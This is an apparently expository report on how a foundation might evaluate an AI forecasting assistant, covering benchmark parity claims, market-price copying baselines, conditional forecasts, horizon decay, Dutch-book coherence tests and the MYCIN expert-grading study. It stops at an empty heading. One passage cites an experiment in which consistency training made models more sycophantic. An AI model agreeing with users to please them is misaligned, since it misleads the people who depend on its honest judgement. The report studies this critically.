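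Frozen pages do not help if the model learned the outcomes in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's information is supposed to end, but they offer it as guidance for users, not as a guarantee. Responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied any knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November, the response described their meeting of 15 November. *Pitfalls* treats this as only suggestive, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025, as would be expected from its January 2026 cutoff.

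This makes it very hard to backtest long forecasts. If the foundation gives a 2026 model a proposal from 2014, the model's training data may include the resulting papers. For this reason, the essay on Astral Codex Ten describes removing all modern knowledge from an AI as the dream experiment. The foundation can, however, backtest on the unpublished milestone reports in its files and drop any project the assistant can identify. But GPT-4o's denial shows that a model's own report of its knowledge is not a reliable check, and the training data may also cover how the whole field developed after 2014.

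### Where AI forecasters stand

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with people comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Superforecasters are people whose earlier forecasts were exceptionally accurate. The institute compared each leading system with them and could not reject the hypothesis that the two were equally accurate, though this does not prove that they were. For the top system, from the developer Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

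The institute acknowledged this. It also cautioned that the statistical adjustment linking the superforecasters' 2024 answers to newer questions becomes less reliable with time, and that rankings can shift as more questions resolve. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

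Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The human forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. A fair comparison would have both sides answer the same questions at the same time, with the humans working as they normally do.

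The forecasting website Metaculus comes closer to this by having ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.26% more. Good Judgment's remark in July that professionals were winning these contests "by a large margin" is therefore out of date, although four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

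The Metaculus Cup result is more dramatic but is weaker evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in September 2026. The human entrants were not necessarily the best available, and the contest lasted four months. Contests can also reward boldness. If many questions depend on one election, a forecaster who treats the result as certain is more likely to win than one who reports honest probabilities, even though her expected score is worse. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these successes to exhibition matches. Overall, the evidence suggests that on public questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are close to very good human forecasters and may equal them.

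### The copying baseline

Some of that accuracy may come from other forecasters. For each question from a market or forecasting website, ForecastBench gives systems the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. A market price can be read as a probability, so a system that copies it will look skilled whenever the market is accurate. The copying baseline is the score a system would earn by copying alone. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

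Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis posted on an internet forum, calculated the baseline from ForecastBench's public data and code. The benchmark converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score B into an index,

100 × (1 − √B).

Market prices on the day the forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0769, so a system that submitted those prices would get an index of 72.3. The older prices in the prompts had a Brier score about 0.0076 worse, so a system that copied them would get a Brier score of 0.0845 and an index of 70.9.

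| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improved the scores of the institute's baseline models by more than 16 points, but they would have done even better by submitting that price unchanged as their forecast. Without the price, they did barely better than someone who always answers 50%.

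Dominus also tested 527 entries individually, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. If every entry were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would look significantly better by chance at the usual 5% level. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market.

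Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi AI, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi AI, because the institute singled out Cassi AI's system after the system had come top on largely the same questions.

The headline that 442 entries did worse than "the price they were shown" has a more serious problem. The test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one shown and more accurate. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than that newer price. If the older price was worse by the usual 0.0076 on their questions too, they beat the price they saw by about 0.025. The analysis therefore does not establish that nobody beat the price in the prompt, and fewer than 442 entries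 probably did worse than it. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries did no better than the baseline for the older price and 88% did no better than the baseline for the newer one, though these counts make no allowance for chance.

Dominus compared the analysis with the institute's method papers and says they had already disclosed its main elements. The papers report that the top models all had access to the crowd's forecast on market questions, and that the best model without it was less accurate. They also explain that the institute measures difficulty by the market's error, so only forecasters who outperform the market can rank above it. The institute told Dominus that the due-date price is the right standard for systems with tools, presumably because they can look up the current price. Dominus adds the baseline and the count of entries below it. A forecast close to the market price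 doesn't prove that the system copied it, since two good forecasters may agree.

Evaluators can also test whether combining a system's forecasts with the market's improves on the market alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that their system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but that an average of the two was more accurate than the market. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found little such benefit in 25 rounds of ForecastBench, although the paper is a company's unreviewed preprint. The difference may come from the systems, since Alur and colleagues built theirs around extensive searches and combined many forecasts. Trading profits are more direct evidence of an advantage over the market, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction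 market Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and newspapers do not report on traders who lose small stakes.

The foundation has no market in its proposals, but its files may contain reviewers' scores. If the assistant reads them, the programme officer should convert the average score into a probability, using a rule fitted on older projects, and check whether the assistant does better. She should also run the assistant without the scores. The institute's baseline models lost nearly all their accuracy without the market price, and most hard questions have no price or crowd forecast.

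### Conditional and causal forecasts

All the foundation's claims begin "if the foundation funds this project", which makes them conditional forecasts. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The experts quoted in the essay expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is preparing a new test. Until its results are available, AI's parity with top superforecasters on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that it can forecast the foundation's claims as well as they can.

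A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead the panel. Suppose the assistant cannot distinguish between 100 proposals, but the panel can tell which 50 are strong and which 50 are weak. If funded, strong projects succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 20%. The panel funds 40 strong proposals and 10 weak ones. 24 of the strong projects and 2 of the weak ones succeed, which is 52% of those funded. An assistant that gave every proposal a 52% chance of success "if funded" would be perfectly calibrated on the funded projects. But if the panel trusted that number and funded all 100, only 40 would succeed.

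The 52% is the chance of success given that the panel chose the project, written P(success | funded). The panel needs the chance of success if it funds the project regardless of how promising it looks, which is a causal question, written P(success | do(funded)). The essay describes a way to estimate this causal probability from separate conditional forecasts for every combination of relevant facts, such as strong or weak team and new or proven method. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar. Nobody has tested how well the approach works, and it can correct only for facts that someone thought to include.

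In Freeciv, researchers can check causal forecasts directly. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing, let the game continue and scored the forecasts against what happened. One experiment switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and another added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models had a small average gain on the researchers' measure of response to the change. In a control, conditional wording that changed nothing left Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the real change of government, its score was 0.360, so it was reacting to more than the wording. But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, so a model can react to a change and still forecast its effects badly. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations that are too small for firm conclusions.

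How far such results carry over to real decisions is also uncertain. Across 30 models, rankings on the game's yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's data questions. They correlated at 0.48 with a general index of AI capability, so the game may measure overall capability as much as any special skill at forecasting. The essay suggests that the game could still show how much accuracy a model loses between ordinary, conditional and causal questions, even if all three are harder in the real world. This is plausible but untested. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that good scores on it do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

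### Long-range forecasts

According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the only encouraging evidence about very long forecasts comes from one study of 25-year predictions by human forecasters. In that study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, which makes long forecasts more feasible. If a border has a 1% chance of moving in any year, it has a 22% chance of moving within 25 years, and a forecaster who knows only the yearly rate can be well calibrated. Medical breakthroughs are less regular, so success with slow-moving subjects would not show that anyone can forecast such breakthroughs.

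AI systems' forecasts can get worse quickly as the horizon lengthens. In ForecastBench-Sim, the nine models' average Brier score went from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%. Their ranges also became unreliable. When a model gives a tenth percentile for a civilisation's treasury, the result should fall below it 10% of the time. In one analysis, the result fell below it about half the time at the longest horizons.

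The systems that do best on short forecasts may even do worst on long ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. They scored each range with a measure equal to the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. Across 28 models, the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67 at 30 turns but −0.42 at 210. The correlation also reversed on records of American measles epidemics before the vaccine, from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. The 95% intervals for both negative correlations only just excluded zero.

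The cause appears to be growth that accelerates and then stops. In simulated epidemics, the more capable models detected the exponential trend and projected it further, so their upper estimates were far too high when an intervention ended the growth. When the growth was linear but still ended in a crash, more capable models again did better than less capable ones. Telling models that the data were COVID-19 cases reversed the more capable models' disadvantage, but telling them that the data showed hyperinflation made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

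This problem did not show up on yes-or-no questions, where more capable models did better in the same game at long range, with a correlation of 0.45. A forecaster asked whether a treasury will exceed 1,000 gold gets the same penalty whether she expected 2,000 or two million. If the foundation wants to know how many patients a treatment will reach in ten years, it should ask the assistant for a range and score the whole range. It should also not assume that the assistant with the best one-year record is the best choice for ten-year questions.

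### Measuring decay with horizon

To find out how quickly the assistant's accuracy declines with distance, the programme officer needs claims that differ only in how far ahead they look. She can ask about the same projects and kind of milestone at six months, one year, two years and four years. If she compares six-month enrolment targets with four-year clinical results, she cannot tell whether the assistant did worse because of the distance or the subject. She can also ask about one event repeatedly as it approaches, so that only the distance changes.

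She should also compare the assistant with someone who always states the base rate at each horizon, because a raw Brier score depends on how uncertain the events are. Skill is the share of that person's score that the assistant removes:

skill = 1 − (assistant's Brier score ÷ base-rate Brier score).

Suppose the foundation's records look like this:

| Horizon | Assistant | Always the base rate | Skill |
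|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.12 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 1 year | 0.15 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 2 years | 0.19 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 4 years | 0.22 | 0.25 | 12% |

Skill falls by roughly nine percentage points each time the horizon doubles. If that continues, the assistant will have no skill at ten years. But a curve that levels off at 10% fits these four data points nearly as well, and it is impossible to tell which is right from the table or any other short-range data. The programme officer can defend a claim about skill at five years, but for ten years she should report the range of estimates from reasonable curves.

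The decline in accuracy at longer horizons can also be expressed in time, which lets a panel see how much further ahead a better forecaster can predict. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from those that would not as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic believes people still have an advantage over machines at longer horizons, but says that good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

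### What tested and untested questions must share

Suppose the assistant gives 70% to each of 400 proposals. The foundation funds 80, and 52 of those succeed, a success rate of 65%. The rate for all 400 would be 13% if every rejected project would have failed, and 93% if every one would have succeeded. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the rejected projects compare with the funded ones. If the programme officer assumes that the rejected projects' success rate would have been within 15 points of 65%, the overall rate must be between 53% and 77%.

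To apply the 65% directly to rejected proposals, she has to assume that

P(true | confidence, known features, resolved) = P(true | confidence, known features, unresolved).

In words, once she knows the assistant's confidence and the features she has recorded, she should learn nothing more about whether a claim is true from finding out whether it will ever resolve. The panel's judgement can easily break this condition, as in the example of the strong and weak proposals. The foundation can test it by choosing a few rejected proposals by lottery and funding them. Five a year would give 20 cases after four years, enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about 22 percentage points. That is imprecise but would reveal a large difference.

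The tested and untested questions must also call for the same kind of judgement. Critics of ForecastBench have found that it includes questions about chess ratings and about whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Doing well on these is weak evidence of good judgement about vaccines. Errors may carry over to untested questions more readily than successes do. In work for Liptay and colleagues, expert forecasters examined 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found significant errors of reasoning in 24. A common error was misjudging whether leaders would do what they had announced. The model gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would go on strike, largely because their union's president had threatened it, but the union settled. Grant proposals consist mostly of announced plans, so the foundation should check whether its assistant believes them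 too readily.

Before relying on an inference about questions that cannot resolve, the programme officer can test the same kind of inference on questions that will resolve late. She can use the assistant's record on one-year claims to predict its skill and calibration on four-year claims, and record her prediction before the outcomes are known. If the prediction fails, she has no good reason to apply the record to ten-year claims. If it succeeds for several kinds of project, a further extension of similar size becomes more credible. She can test an inference across subjects sooner, by predicting the assistant's results on cancer projects from its results on vaccines. Some questions, such as the disputed probability of human extinction, are too unlike anything she could test this way. For those, an evaluator has to rely on checks that need no outcome, starting with whether the assistant's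 probabilities are coherent.

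## Testing for coherence without any answers

If the assistant gives a rejected vaccine project a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, at least one number is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. The programme officer can see this without funding the project or waiting ten years. Coherence tests apply the same reasoning to larger sets of claims.

### A bet that cannot lose

If the assistant's probabilities are fair prices for tickets that pay a dollar, the programme officer can sell it a ticket on success for 70 cents and a ticket on failure for 40 cents. She collects $1.10 and pays out exactly one dollar, so she makes ten cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

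The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that wins in every outcome. If the probabilities all come from one consistent distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so its profit cannot be positive in every outcome. The theorem also shows, less obviously, that if no consistent distribution fits the probabilities, a Dutch book exists. An evaluator who searches all possible bets and finds no guaranteed profit has therefore checked every rule of probability that applies to those events.

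Andrews and Sarkar turned the theorem into a practical test in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026). The foundation could use it to check the assistant's forecasts of how many volunteers the vaccine team will have vaccinated by the end of 2028. The programme officer first lists outcomes that cannot overlap: fewer than 10, 10 to 29, 30 to 99, and 100 or more. Every event she asks about is a group of these outcomes. For example, "at least 30" covers the last two. She then asks about each event in a separate session, so the assistant cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

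Finally, she computes the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

A linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity within limits, finds the stakes that maximise the profit in the worst outcome. The stakes can total at most 1, counting bets both for and against.

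The result also shows how far the probabilities are from being coherent. If a system gives 70% for success and 40% for failure, the guaranteed profit is 0.05 per unit staked, and lowering each number by five points, to 65% and 35%, makes them coherent. In general, the guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the size of the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single probability.

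In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model forecast a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, she collects a third and pays out a third. If it doesn't, she collects nothing and pays out nothing. Either way, she keeps the difference between the two prices, about 0.011.

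### Fifteen models and the next day's share prices

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked for the probabilities of 14 events the next day, each in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date. The mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making the Mistral model's 14 probabilities coherent would therefore require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

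The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. This is partly because share returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the curve could expect to score about 0.205 on these events. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

In further experiments, the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made them more coherent. Instructions on how to forecast or a news headline about the company made them much less coherent. Irrelevant remarks also made them less coherent, such as the person asking mentioning that they had had coffee that morning. Incoherence rose most when the person offered an uninformed guess of 70% or expressed optimism, and some remarks increased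 it about tenfold. Randomness explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

When the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. A test that asks related questions together can therefore make an assistant look coherent even though it will give the panel incoherent answers, because the panel asks one question at a time. The panel may also get better probabilities by asking about related claims together.

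The researchers also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The mean profits were 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day. These prompts also told the model to assume the company would survive, so the longer horizon may not be what raised the profits. But the foundation can run this test on ten-year claims today. It should compare assistants only on identical sets of events, because adding events to a set can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

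### Simpler checks on pairs and triples

Listing every outcome is practical for a count of volunteers but awkward for largely unrelated events. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used small groups of related questions instead. They took base questions from forecasting websites and news articles, had a language model write the related ones, and asked each forecaster every question separately.

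The table below shows five of the ten checks. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini on the website questions. A pair of answers fails the negation check if it is at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, and the other checks use an equivalent threshold. The last two columns show the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

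| Check | Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more likely than either, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
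| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

For the vaccine project, a consequence check compares the probabilities the assistant gives for "at least 100 volunteers" and "at least 30 volunteers". A conditional check needs three answers. If the assistant gives an 80% chance that the trial takes place and a 50% chance of good antibody results if it does, it should give a 40% chance that both happen.

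Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, rely mainly on the negation check but record the direction of the error. They wrote 60 short scenarios with no known answer, such as someone taking an exam, and asked 16 models separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. A model's "skew" is its average for

P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Fourteen models had a positive skew, ranging from 4.2 to 16.6 points, which the paper interprets as optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews of 5.1 and 7.7 points. When a scenario stated the success rate, every model repeated it correctly and the skew disappeared. A useful check therefore has to make the model estimate something.

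The negative and positive skews are inconsistencies, but they don't show pessimism or optimism. The formula treats success and failure identically, so it cannot show which of the two a model overrated. GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of 13.1, gave success about 57% and failure about 56% on average. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic. An assistant that overrates every project's chance of success would still have a skew of zero if its two answers added up to 100%. The foundation can use the measure to check whether the assistant's totals are above or below 100%, but it needs outcomes to find out whether the assistant is too hopeful.

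### Systems that return probabilities directly

Some newer systems return probabilities without writing any text. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, reads a document and a question with fixed options and gives each option a probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev on 160 items that each had exactly one correct label out of three. Some were pairs of sentences, where the second might follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. The others were biomedical research questions.

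Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 100%, and their sum was off by an average of 6.4 points. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, was off by 12.2 points when it stated its probabilities and by 29.3 points when the researchers read them from its token probabilities. Its stated probabilities tended to add up to more than 100%, while its token probabilities added up to much less. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation. A coherence score therefore depends on both the model and how its confidence is extracted, so the foundation should run its tests with the method the panel will use.

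Jev did worse with three options than with two. When the researchers asked about each option separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 114% on average. A grant panel that asked separately whether a trial would succeed, fail or be inconclusive could get a similar total, so it should not treat the three answers as one distribution.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared two ways of asking Jev and a small open system called Laya to classify a text. In one, the system chose directly among all the specific labels. In the other, it gave probabilities for broad categories and then for the labels within each, which were multiplied to get a second probability for every label. A coherent system would give the same answer both ways. On a set of customer requests with 150 labels, Jev's accuracy was 91.0% when it chose directly and 68.1% when it went through the categories. Going through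 the categories raised Laya's accuracy from 23.1% to 44.4%.

An inconsistency cannot show which answer to trust. In these results, the direct answers were better for Jev and worse for Laya. Sometimes the questions may cause the inconsistency. Jev classified a request for help with an electricity bill as "pay bill" with certainty, but put the same request in the broad category "utility". The dataset puts bill payments under "banking", and a sensible person might have made the same mistake.

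### From coherence to accuracy

Correcting an incoherent set of forecasts is certain to improve the set, though only slightly. Suppose the programme officer replaces 70% for success and 40% for failure with 65% and 35%. If the project succeeds, the two squared errors add up to 0.245 instead of 0.250. If it fails, they add up to 0.845 instead of 0.850. The improvement is guaranteed only for the pair as a whole. If the project succeeds, the forecast of success is worse after the correction, because 65% is further from the truth than 70%.

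The rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy in the share-price study may not hold for other subjects, such as vaccines. No forecaster can know much about tomorrow's share price, so differences in accuracy there probably come mostly from avoidable errors such as incoherence. Forecasters can differ far more in what they know about vaccines, and a coherence test cannot detect missing knowledge. Some of the models may also have learned the share prices in training, which would affect their accuracy scores but not the validity of the coherence test.

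Paleka and colleagues used questions on a wider range of subjects and found less consistent correlations. Forecasters that were less coherent on the negation check were less accurate on the website questions but more accurate on the news questions. Some of the positive correlations may reflect general ability, since a stronger model tends to be both more coherent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Results on the conditional check correlated more strongly than that on both sets, which makes it the best candidate for a stand-in for accuracy, but the researchers tested only a limited selection of models from 2024. All of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within days or months, and nobody has shown that the relation holds for ten-year claims.

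A system can also be coherent and badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. An assistant that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Coherence tests are therefore much better at exposing bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. If the assistant's two answers about a project imply chances of 70% and 40%, at least one is off by 15 points or more, but two answers that agree may still both be wrong by any amount.

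The foundation can test whether coherence is related to accuracy in its own field. For projects with results, the programme officer can group similar projects and, within each group, compare the Brier scores of forecasts that passed the checks with those of forecasts that failed. If the failed forecasts scored clearly worse, a failed check on a rejected proposal is a reason to trust that forecast less. If there was no difference, passing the checks should not raise anyone's confidence in the assistant.

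### What training does to coherence

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more coherent. For each question, their program asked GPT-4o mini some related questions and adjusted the answers to reduce the guaranteed profit from betting against them. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks the program used, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks. The example of the 65% and 35% forecasts helps explain why, since a correction guaranteed to improve the forecasts as a group can still worsen the forecast for the original question.

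Training a model for accuracy may improve its coherence more than training it for coherence improves its accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores, not coherence. They report that the model became more accurate and better calibrated, and that it also did much better on consistency checks for long-range forecasts. An evaluator should still ask for the results of each check separately, because a large gain on conjunctions could hide a loss on negation in a combined score.

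Ordinary chat training can shift a model's probabilities in either direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw models with their chat versions, which differ only in the later stages of training. The skew fell in all five pairs from the Qwen family and rose in all four from the Llama family. For Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from −6.4 to +18.7. The foundation should therefore repeat its coherence tests whenever the supplier updates the assistant.

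Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency directly. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with overcautious, uninformative answers, and they recommend combining this training with rewards for helpful, specific ones. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more willing to agree with the user. If suppliers adopt such training, a good score on the standard checks will be weaker evidence of good forecasting, and the foundation will need some checks that suppliers have not seen.

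### Choosing checks and reading a failure

Some checks are easy to pass by luck. An assistant that answered with random numbers would pass a consequence check half the time, but its answers for a claim and its negation would add up to within five points of 100% only about 10% of the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) recommends prioritizing constraints that are hard to satisfy by chance, and scores models by their improvement over chance. Its experiments concern next-word predictions, but the advice also applies to stated confidence.

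The checks should also resemble the panel's decisions. Grant proposals often differ in the strength of their evidence, so the programme officer could write four versions of one proposal: one with no pilot data, one with results in mice, one with results in monkeys and one with a small human trial. The assistant's confidence should rise at each step. This expectation depends on experts agreeing that each result is good news, so it is not strictly a rule of probability, but models often fail this kind of test. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, five models broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases but failed to follow the direction of the evidence in 27% to 47%. Part of the difference arises because the second test is harder to pass by luck, since four random numbers fall in the right order only once in 24 attempts on average.

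Forecasts of breakthroughs need a stricter standard because small gaps matter more for rare events. Suppose the assistant gives a breakthrough a 2% chance and no breakthrough a 99% chance. The total is one point too high, but the second answer implies a 1% chance of a breakthrough, half what the first answer gives. Paleka and colleagues' measure penalises gaps near 0% and 100% more heavily than gaps in the middle, yet this pair scores 0.002, well below their failure threshold of 0.01. The programme officer should compare the two implied chances as a ratio.

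When a check fails, she should first make sure that the claims are related as she assumed. The negation has to keep the original claim's deadline, its threshold and the condition that the foundation funds the project. She can then compare the gap with how much the answers vary when the same question is repeated. Li and colleagues did this with Jev and estimated that chance alone would produce a gap of 1.3 points, so the observed gap of 6.4 points was a real inconsistency. The wording may have caused some of it, because the answers for two descriptions of the same event differed by 6.0 points.

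If the failure is real, averages can help locate its source. Exactly one of Li and colleagues' three labels applied to each item, so the average probability for "the label is X" should have been 33.3%. Jev's average was 38.0%, while its average for "the label is not X" was within one percentage point of the correct 66.7%. Most of the systematic error therefore came from the positive questions. The foundation can run the same check on any set of outcomes where exactly one must happen.

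She still has to decide which number to give the panel. If one way of asking has produced better Brier scores on resolved claims of the same kind, she should use the answer it gives. If she has no such record, she should report both answers. An assistant that puts success at 70% and failure at 40% has in effect given two chances of success, 70% and 60%. If the panel would fund the project at one figure and reject it at the other, it should not base its decision on the assistant's estimate.

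## Grading against experts who disagree

The programme officer can check the assistant's coherence and can also ask experts to grade its judgements on rejected proposals, but experts disagree. The MYCIN team faced this problem in the 1970s and designed a test to account for it.

### The blinded test of MYCIN

In a first evaluation, specialists judged the MYCIN program's advice on blood infections. The team found the results hard to interpret, partly because the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. The specialists also knew which advice came from the program, which could have swayed their judgments.

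*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the second attempt. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as the tenth prescription for each case.

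Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, graded the results. They wrote their own recommendation for each case, then saw the ten prescriptions in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one came from a computer. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable, and the first two marks counted as acceptable.

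| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most graders, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

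MYCIN scored 65%, while the best of the five faculty specialists scored 62.5%, even though three of them were qualified to be graders themselves. When experts disagree, even an excellent prescriber scores far below 100%. An evaluator can find out how far below only by having human answers graded in the same way, and without that comparison MYCIN's score would look poor. The student's 30% shows that the graders could recognise weak prescribing.

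The last two columns can conflict. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the graders. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN therefore failed to win a majority, even though its drug worked against the infection. The county hospital's doctors also missed no treatable infection, but they did it by prescribing broadly. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

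The study used only ten cases, and MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. The researchers' significance test shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. Its degrees of freedom suggest that it treated the graders as the sample, so it accounts for variation between graders but not between patients. The graders saw the prescriptions without certainty factors, so the study cannot show whether MYCIN's confidence was calibrated.

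### Agreement with the people who built the system

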